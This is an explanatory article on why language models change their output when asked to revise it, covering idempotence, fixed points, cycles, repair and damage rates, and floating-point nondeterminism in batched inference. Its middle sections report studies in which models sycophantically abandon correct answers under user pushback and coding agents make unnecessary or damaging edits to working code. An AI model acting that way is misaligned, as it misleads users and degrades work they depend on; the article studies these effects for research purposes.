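# Non-idempotence of large language models: why asking a model to improve its own answer changes the output

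## What idempotence means, and what happens when a model is asked again

In mathematics and computing, an operation is idempotent if applying it a second time changes nothing. Sorting a list is idempotent because sorting it again leaves it unchanged. Rounding to the nearest whole number is also idempotent, since 3.7 becomes 4 and 4 stays 4. Adding one is not, since 3 becomes 4 and then 5. Formally, an operation R is idempotent if R(R(x)) = R(x) for every input x. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce introduced the term in 1870. Programmers care about the property because software may repeat an operation by accident. If a shop's software sends the same payment order twice, for example, the second order should have no effect.

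A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. People often ask one for an essay, a proof or a piece of code, and then ask it to improve what it wrote, a practice called self-refinement. The output usually changes, even when the second request adds no new information, and a third request often changes it again. Language models are called non-idempotent because repeating the request changes the output in this way. This matters to users, who have to decide whether to ask for another revision, and to anyone who evaluates or reproduces a system that revises its own answers.

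### Determinism is a separate property

An operation is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. A deterministic operation need not reach a fixed output when it runs repeatedly on its own output. For example, a function that swaps the words "begin" and "start" always turns "We begin with a prologue" into "We start with a prologue". Applied to that result, it returns the original sentence, so repeated runs alternate between the two sentences forever.

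At least one real model behaves just like the toy. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) switched off random choice, had models rephrase a sentence about a prologue, and fed each result back with the same prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, swapped "begin" and "start" in each of the six rounds shown. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped the original wording immediately, then alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

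An operation can also be idempotent without being deterministic. For example, an operation might keep one random item of a list and discard the rest. Applying it again changes nothing, because only one item is left. Since neither property implies the other, making a model's outputs reproducible does not guarantee that its revisions will stop changing the text, and even if they do, the final text may differ from run to run.

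### What one call to a model involves

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the input to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the input, and the process repeats. The procedure usually picks at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A different pick early in an answer changes the input for every later token, so two runs of the same prompt can produce very different answers.

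Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has an 87% chance of being picked at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2. Setting T to exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that allows this setting usually just picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding).

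Greedy decoding, or "temperature 0", is deterministic in theory. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this holds only if the weights, the prompt and the numerical environment stay fixed, and that small numerical differences can arise on a shared commercial service. Many current models, including some leading ones, no longer let users outside the company choose this setting. Anthropic warns developers in its migration guide that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra lacks that option, though the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have it.

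A model carries nothing over from one call to the next except the text that the next call contains. That text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. The earlier replies need not come from the model, since a developer can write them by hand. So when a user asks a model to improve "your answer", only a label on a message identifies the answer as the model's own.

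A model's input can include text the user hasn't seen. Reasoning models produce hidden intermediate text before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-5.6 models by default put the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the context, while earlier models leave it out. Two chats with identical visible histories can therefore give the model different inputs.

### Three ways of asking again

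"I asked it again" can describe three different procedures, and they test different things.

| What the user does | What the model receives the second time | What a changed output shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the same prompt again | The original prompt, with no draft | Rerun variation: the system is not deterministic |
| Feeds only the output back through the same revision request | The request and the latest draft | At temperature 0, that the draft was not yet stable under this request |
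| Writes "improve this" again in the same conversation | The question, every draft and every request so far | A mixture of the request's effect and the history's |

Testing idempotence in the strict sense requires giving the model only its previous output, so that the same operation acts on its own result. In a conversation, the input grows with each turn. By the second "improve this", it contains two drafts and an earlier request for improvement, which suggests that the first revision fell short. A model could therefore leave a draft unchanged when given it alone but rewrite the same draft in a conversation.

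Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, calls the two kinds of loop "replace" and "append". A replace loop keeps only the latest output, and an append loop keeps adding to a transcript. Kaplanski treats the rule for what to keep as a part of the system separate from the model. That seems right, since the same model with the same request can behave differently under the two rules.

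In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real multi-turn conversations and had four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, answer with all or part of the history. With GPT-5 as the judge, keeping only the most recent exchange often worked as well as keeping everything, but deleting the whole history made the answers substantially worse. A model's earlier replies can also carry errors into later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a rival method. With the old reply in context, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the new code, where it was a bug. With the old reply removed, the model wrote correct code. Most of the turns in the study were ordinary follow-up questions, so the result does not show how large the effect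 is when someone repeatedly asks for the same draft to be improved. Still, because the history affects the answers, a test run inside one chat window measures something other than idempotence.

### Passes, fixed points and cycles

A revision request is the prompt that asks a model to improve, check or correct a draft, and a pass is one application of that request to the current draft. Suppose that the model, the wording of the request and the decoding settings all stay the same. At temperature 0 a pass is then a function R from texts to texts. Starting from a draft V₀, repeated passes produce a sequence in which

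V₍ₜ₊₁₎ = R(Vₜ),

which is how Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write it. Above temperature 0 a pass gives a probability distribution instead: P(y | x) is the probability that draft x comes back as text y. Geng and colleagues treat the resulting sequence as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. That holds here because the loop carries no history.

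A fixed point is a text that the revision request returns unchanged, so that R(x) = x. An operation is idempotent exactly when all its outputs are fixed points, however much the first application changes the input. A strict test of idempotence therefore applies the revision request twice and compares the two results. If a model answers a question and the answer changes when a user asks for an improvement, the first answer was not a fixed point. The request could still be idempotent, because the first answer was a response to the question and not an output of the revision request.

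When a model's output is random, the natural condition for idempotence is that any text a pass can produce must come back unchanged from another pass with probability 1. Requiring only that two passes give the same distribution of texts as one is too weak. If the request is to throw the draft away and write a fresh haiku, the distribution of haiku is the same after two passes as after one, but the second pass nearly always changes the haiku itself.

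A cycle is a set of two or more texts that repeated passes visit in turn without end, like the two prologue sentences. At temperature 0, a sequence of outputs can only end in a fixed point or a cycle. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible texts, so the sequence must eventually return to one it has already visited and repeat from there. This argument gives no useful bound on how long that takes, because the number of possible texts is so large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token texts. Experiments have to measure how soon real texts settle.

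Those experiments usually measure change by edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Wu and colleagues divide this by the length of the longer text, so that 0 means identical. Going from "We begin with a prologue." to "We start with a prologue." replaces 5 characters out of 25, a distance of 0.20. They count a text as approximately settled once two passes in a row each change it by less than 0.02 and alter its word count by less than 3%. Edit distance doesn't measure whether a change improves the text. If a model kept swapping "begin" and "start", the prologue sentence would never count as settled, although the two versions mean nearly the same thing. A pass that turned "increases" into "decreases" in a 1,500-character abstract would score only about 0.001.

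Their results also include a small demonstration that a model at temperature 0 does not behave as a true function in practice. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At temperature 0, all 50 reached a version that came back exactly unchanged. If R were deterministic, those versions would have stayed unchanged on every later pass, since the same input would give the same output. But on the tenth pass only 92% of the abstracts came back unchanged, so four of them had started changing again. The edits were tiny, with an average distance of 0.0003 on that pass. Anyone who checks for fixed points on a commercial service should run the check more than once.

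### Why change is not in itself a fault

When answers are either right or wrong, two rates describe the effect of a pass. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that the pass corrects; some papers call it the error correction rate or critique score. The damage rate d is the share of right answers that the pass makes wrong. It is also called the error introduction rate, and it equals one minus the confidence level. A change from one wrong answer to another counts toward neither rate.

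Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that a revision pass has a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%. The pass repairs 6 of the 20 wrong answers and damages 8 of the 80 right ones, so 14 answers change status and 78 are right afterward. Accuracy falls even though the repair rate is three times the damage rate, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

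A method that improves a draft step by step has to change it at each step, so non-idempotence is not in itself a defect. Self-Refine, in which a model alternates between criticising its draft and rewriting it, could not work otherwise. An operation that returns every text unchanged is idempotent but useless. Whether a further change indicates a mistake also depends on the request. "Correct the spelling" has a natural end state, so a further change on the second pass means that the first pass missed something or the second broke something, whereas "Make this better" has no such end state. When a text keeps changing, the useful questions are whether the changes improve it and whether they stop.

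Experiments have found both outcomes. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models exact feedback on their drafts for up to eight rounds of revision. On tasks that required an exact text length, several models were still improving in the later rounds, while others stalled early. Average success across all tasks ranged from 17.4% for the worst model to 99.8% for the best. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information about the correct answer each pass added on MalAlgoQA, a question-answering benchmark, over up to five passes. When a model revised only its own previous output, the gain levelled off immediately. The studies differed in both tasks and feedback, so the contrast does not prove that feedback made the difference, though it is an obvious possible explanation.

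## Why a request to improve an answer changes it

Asking a model to improve its answer changes several things at once. The model receives a different input, it does more computation, and the request implies that the draft falls short and is sometimes phrased as a challenge. Any of these can change the output, and so can variation between runs. An ordinary chat combines them, so the best evidence comes from experiments that vary one and hold the rest fixed.

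### The model receives a different input

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the simplest explanation in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them*. He argues that each message poses an entirely new problem, because a model keeps nothing between calls. He was discussing an experiment in which Max Woolf gave Claude a small Python puzzle and then kept replying "write better code". Claude found faster methods, but some revisions added new bugs or needless complexity. In the first message, Woolf asks for a program, while his next message amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it". If these are different tasks, as Willison argues, we should expect different outputs.

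The input differs, but Willison also wrote that it "isn't really important" that the model wrote the earlier code. Researchers have tested a similar claim.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then repeated the question with advice attributed to another model. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Gemma never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank. When a further experiment attributed the first answer to a different model, the gap disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2%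 of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

So authorship matters, at least for short factual answers. The result also shows that a visible draft tends to keep the answer from changing. If the draft is in the input and the output still changes, something else must be causing the change, and the instruction is the obvious candidate.

Newer models also tend to keep an answer that is already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, planted verdicts on moral questions in the earlier turns of conversations with commercial models, then asked for the verdict again without pushing back. When the planted verdict was one the model itself gave only occasionally, the models abandoned it about half as often as they would have if they had answered afresh. When the planted text also gave a rationale, they abandoned it about 40% as often. It is unclear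 how far this applies to essays or programs, because a verdict can only stay or flip, while a long text can take small edits in thousands of places.

### The pass adds computation

A model writes one token at a time, so it has already written the opening of a proof when it reaches a step that fails. When it revises, the whole draft is part of the input, so even the first new token can depend on the draft's last line. Revising also adds computation, because the model does another round of calculation for each new token.

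Chain of thought also works this way, because the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer and can then use those steps as input. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that telling an AI to "make it better" is "just a folk method of getting an LLM to do Chain of Thought" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The quotation dates from September 10, 2024, two days before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models do much of this work before they show a first answer, so an extra pass probably adds less for them than it did for earlier models.

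The best direct evidence comes from Huang and Zhang, who asked six models arithmetic questions. For each question, the model had to follow two counters through several rounds of updates and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. A scripted user then pushed back. In a matched control, the researchers deleted the pushback but still asked for the answer again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies in the control. That rose to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite kinds of pushback, and most of the replies with calculations ended on the right answer. When the user gave a fairly confident opposing opinion, almost all of the change in the model's answers came from replies that recalculated. The model was also far more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

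Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, switched sides 98% of the time when it was given the same opposing opinion and wrote no calculations, and such replies accounted for most of its changes. It abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. So added computation explains the changes in one model but little in another from the same company. Written calculations are also only a rough sign of computation, since a model may do some of the work without showing it.

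More passes add little if the model has nothing to work out. Tran (2026, *Not One Belief*) asked Qwen2.5-7B short trivia questions, then told it to answer again, briefly, and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Of 81 answers that were still wrong after the first such request, further requests up to the fifth turn corrected two, and a fresh chat corrected none. Giving the model the correct answer corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the phrasing. Rereading an answer doesn't supply a missing fact, and the instruction to be brief also left no room for calculation.

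Mollick's explanation is plausible but unproven for essays, proofs and longer programs. A clean test would compare a revision with an equal amount of extra writing that didn't start from a draft.

### The request implies a defect

Asking a model to fix a program suggests that the program is broken, and asking it to improve an answer suggests that the answer could be better. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studies what happens when a model is repeatedly asked to fix bugs in a program, whether or not it has any. The study used 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each. The programs, some correct and some not, had a median length of about 40 lines. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test for its problem, an average of 23 tests.

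The two models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On each pass, the model received only the current program, with no test results and no record of earlier edits. In one version of the experiment, it wrote out the whole corrected file. In the other, it named the most important bug and gave the lines to replace and their replacements. The prompt for these search-and-replace edits included a statement that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and an instruction to write "None" if the model found none.

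The table gives the repair and damage rates at temperature 0, counted over all passes in runs that began with a correct or an incorrect program.

| Model and type of edit | Repair rate, correct start | Damage rate, correct start | Repair rate, incorrect start | Damage rate, incorrect start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, search-and-replace | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
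| Qwen, search-and-replace | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

With search-and-replace edits, each pass had at least a 25% chance of breaking a correct program and at most a 6% chance of fixing an incorrect one. Whole-file edits did much less damage. Wang-Lin and colleagues conclude that the damage rate (how often correct programs break) exceeds the repair rate (how often incorrect programs are fixed). The one exception was Gemini's whole-file edits when the starting program was incorrect. Qwen's damage rates in those runs are rough because few of its incorrect programs became correct. At temperature 0.7, every rate was lower, and the damage rate exceeded the repair rate in all eight comparisons, though by 0.2 percentage points or less in two of them.

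Many runs ended in cycles. In one, Gemini replaced the expression "l - k + 1" with "l - k" on one pass and changed it back on the next. Both times, the reason it gave was an objection to the expression it was about to insert. Search-and-replace edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one. The researchers suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent or return to one preferred version, but they didn't test this. Some runs stopped changing even though the model hadn't approved the program. Sometimes the model reported a bug and then replaced the lines with identical ones, or tried to replace lines that weren't in the program.

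Wang-Lin and colleagues also examined Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and kept the programs for which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. They averaged the activations separately for the "yes" and "no" programs and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that separates programs the model classifies as buggy from those it classifies as bug-free, whether or not the classification is correct.

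In steering, researchers add such a direction to a model's activations while it runs, or subtract it. When Wang-Lin and colleagues subtracted it, Qwen stopped editing, so it left correct programs intact but repaired no incorrect ones. Adding it made Qwen report more issues in a separate counting task and slightly lengthened the editing runs. In one demonstration with the direction added, Qwen wrote that a working "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug". With the direction subtracted, it accepted a program that printed "Hello, Word!".

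This is good evidence that an internal judgement of "buggy" drives edits in one small model, but the study has considerable limits. Both models are small and far behind current ones, the programs were single files, and the models had no tests or history. The study also didn't compare its request with a neutral one, so it doesn't show that the wording caused the false alarms.

Other experiments vary the wording. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fix. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 60.5% of the time when it received only the bug report. An explicit instruction to edit the code lowered this to 36.5%. An instruction to reproduce the bug first,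 and to change nothing if there was nothing to fix, raised it to 88.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. Since the code and the bug reports stayed the same, the instruction must have caused the difference.

More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. Permission to do nothing also discouraged necessary edits. When Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty fix instead of the correct one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 18.7% of cases with that permission and 29.3% without it. The wording seems to change how readily a model edits more than how well it tells good code from bad. The steering results fit this, since subtracting the direction preserved correct programs but didn't get broken ones fixed.

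Even a request for an explanation can imply a defect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 tasks met their written requirements. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain and fix the code if the answer was no. The models rejected more correct code when prompts asked for explanations and fixes. An earlier analysis, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), attributes this pattern to a bias toward assuming defects exist. This is a plausible interpretation of the errors, but the experiment did not isolate such a bias.

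All of this evidence concerns code, where tests can show that a change was unnecessary. Requests to improve prose probably work similarly, but the effect is harder to demonstrate because an editor can always find something to change in an essay.

### A challenge acts as social pressure

"Are you sure?" adds no information about the original question, but people often ask it to express doubt, and models respond as if the user doubted their answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark built on this challenge, describes it as forcing the model "to process its previous answer as new input", so the model also computes a second time, on a different input. *Certainty robustness* therefore treats a change as good only if the first answer was wrong.

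The classic demonstration is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), which tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. A simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong, using one of five wordings. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. Every model lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3, with GPT-4 losing 6.4.

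Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the flips weren't random. But most first answers were right, so more answers could get worse than could improve. The rate of change also depended heavily on the wording. Models changed 27% of answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?" They changed 47% when the user disagreed and also claimed a PhD in linguistics, so the credential added nothing to plain disagreement.

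These models are long out of date, and Laban and colleagues had no neutral follow-up to compare the challenges with. More recent studies include a comparison. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its first answer was right or that it was wrong, regardless of whether it was correct. When told it was wrong, the model changed 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. When told it was right, it changed fewer than 3% in either direction. Only the verdict differed between the two conditions, so the verdict caused the gap. The model changed right answers most often after preference optimization, a kind of training that rewards answers people or other models prefer.

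The challenge often also contains a rival answer, which accounts for much of its effect. Tran found that a bare "I think that's wrong" led the model to abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones, whereas stating an answer, true or false, moved the model toward it. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that ended on it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points in small open models. A published figure for how often models give in therefore means little unless one knows whether the challenge named an alternative.

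Current commercial models still change their answers when users push back, though they differ widely. Huang and Zhang tested eleven of them on 240 short moral dilemmas and compared how often each changed its verdict with and without pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user merely questioned the answer in a hedged way. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the hedged challenge. Neither kind of pushback shifted Claude Opus 5's verdicts. Across ten of the models, the effect of a stated opinion was almost unrelated to the effect of a challenge. The effects were largest on dilemmas where the model's own answers were already split.

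These controlled comparisons show that pressure changes answers, but it is less certain that the pressure is social. The usual explanation is sycophancy, which earlier research, as Gupta and colleagues recount, traced to human raters, and the models trained on their judgements, favoring agreeable answers over correct ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that when a supposed adviser disagreed with Gemma, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify, but when the adviser agreed, the adjustment was close to correct. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain this well, because a model that simply deferred to others should overreact to agreement too. The adviser was also another model, not the user, so part of the effect may be a general oversensitivity to contradiction.

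### Models miss errors in their own text

The causes described so far make a model more likely to change its answer, but another effect makes it less likely to. Models often leave an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the first condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "3". In the second, the model's reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. A model that corrects the user's mistake but not its own must have had the knowledge to correct both.

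Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. The mistakes ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could already correct their own errors but needed a trigger to do so. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui connects this to training data, since examples written by reasoning models contain many words such as "wait" and "however", while ordinary training examples rarely do.

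The 64.5% figure describes errors that Tsui planted, so it is weak evidence of how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The planted-error test also varies both whose mistake it is and where the model corrects it, because the model answers a mistake in the user's message with a new reply but has to correct a mistake in its own reply mid-answer.

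A request to revise also starts a new reply, but the draft is still labeled as the model's own. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to this in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labeled as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems. The repetition probably accounts for part of the gain, since the comparison condition showed the claim only once. In a follow-up with one model, setting the repeated claim apart in brackets or tags helped on its own, and adding the label helped further.

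This is more evidence that it matters who wrote the draft. But authorship may affect the final answer much less than it affects what the model points out. The models in this experiment often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step.

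## How to tell the effect of the request from rerun variation

When a user asks a model to revise a text, part of the change may be rerun variation, which would appear even if the user sent exactly the same prompt again. Separating it from the effect of the request requires knowing where rerun variation comes from and then measuring it.

### Sampling

The obvious source of rerun variation is sampling, the random choice of each token. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt at the default settings. Reruns of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were, while the choice of prompt accounted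 for 36%. For the number of ideas, reruns accounted for 34% and the prompt for only 4%, so trying two of these prompts once each and counting the ideas would show very little about the prompts. Brainstorming is an extreme case, though, and a revision that stays close to a draft probably varies less.

The random picks come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. Fixing the seed should reproduce the picks. Hydari and Iqbal point out that on a managed service, a seed usually can't remove variation in the probabilities themselves. Setting the temperature to 0 usually can't remove that variation either.

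### Why outputs differ at temperature 0

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of the rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times.

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

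*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme example. Eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different results when a program added them in 10,000 random orders.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs these models, and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that unpredictable timing among the GPU's many processors, a common explanation for why the order changes between two runs of the same prompt, is mostly not the cause.

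The order of additions changes because of other users' requests. To save time and money, a server groups requests into a batch and processes them together. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up sums differently depending on the batch size. Each processor can do whole sums when the batch is large, but when it is small, it is faster to split a single sum among several processors and then add the parts. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can go through a different order of additions a minute later. The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same set of requests would give the same outputs, but each user controls only their own requests.

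The resulting differences in token scores are tiny. They usually have no effect at temperature 0, because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, but they can change the choice when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on fixed texts, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. The gap between the top two scores was less than 0.05 at all 62, but at only 4.3% of positions overall. Nothing changed when the texts were run alone a second time, so batching must have caused the differences.

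Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found a similar pattern in the token probabilities. They ran test questions 50 times in batches with other questions, using four models and four types of chip. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from the conversion of scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

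p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))),

where z₁ and z₂ are the scores. A small change in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. These shifts also change the probabilities used for sampling, so numerical noise affects outputs above temperature 0 too.

It is less clear whether larger batches increase the variation. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

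A difference in one token can change the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature 0. The answers were each 1,000 tokens long. Eighty were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date. At the 103rd token, 992 answers began giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

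Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most versions differed again almost immediately. A rounding error can therefore produce a large edit distance if it changes a token early in the text. Revisions that mostly copy a draft should be less affected, because the next token is rarely in doubt during copying. That would fit the tiny late edits Wu and colleagues saw at temperature 0.

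Rerun variation can persist even on a server with no other users. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines divergence when requests run strictly one at a time. A server can store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same beginning arrives again. It then processes fewer tokens together, which can also change the order of additions. A quick check can miss variation caused by batching. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching made no difference for texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, it changed about 54% of the score gaps in batches of 8 or 16 and none in batches of 32.

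### Ways to remove the noise

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They also slowed generation. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better kernel for attention, the part of the computation that relates tokens to each other, cut this to 42 seconds.

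Gond and colleagues object that this approach slows down everyone in the batch, including users who don't need reproducible answers. With 11 requests running at once, their server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, throughput fell to 415 tokens per second in batch-invariant mode and to 911 with their own system, LLM-42.

LLM-42 first generates tokens in whatever batch is running. At intervals it recomputes the latest tokens in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions match, the system releases the tokens to the user. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, because small differences in them could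 affect later tokens. Only requests that require determinism go through this check. When every request required it, the system had to recompute at most 11% of tokens, and it was faster than the batch-invariant mode on seven of eight workloads. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding to control the sizes of the computations the kernels receive. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

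Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove this variation by training the model to produce fewer near-ties. They added a penalty of max(0, m − g) to the training objective, where g is the gap between the top two scores and m is a chosen margin. They set m to twice the largest shift that batching normally causes, because the top score could fall by the full shift while the runner-up rises by the same amount. They then compared the model's answers to 256 mathematics questions when it ran alone and in batches of 32. After ordinary training on such questions, 53.8% of the answers differed. With the penalty, 38.1% differed, but accuracy on the full test fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The benefit didn't carry over to programming tasks. This training reduces the number of differences but can't guarantee determinism, because the rounding errors are as large as before.

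### What users can control now

Anyone who runs an open model can switch on a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its mode as off by default. Both modes also work above temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

Users of commercial services have less control. Anthropic's Ruby library documentation warns that results won't be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0, and several newer Claude models don't offer that setting. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects it, as does Claude Opus 5, according to LiteLLM's guide *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that model ignores it. This is worse for an experimenter than a rejection, because a program that sets the temperature to 0 gets ordinary sampling without any warning.

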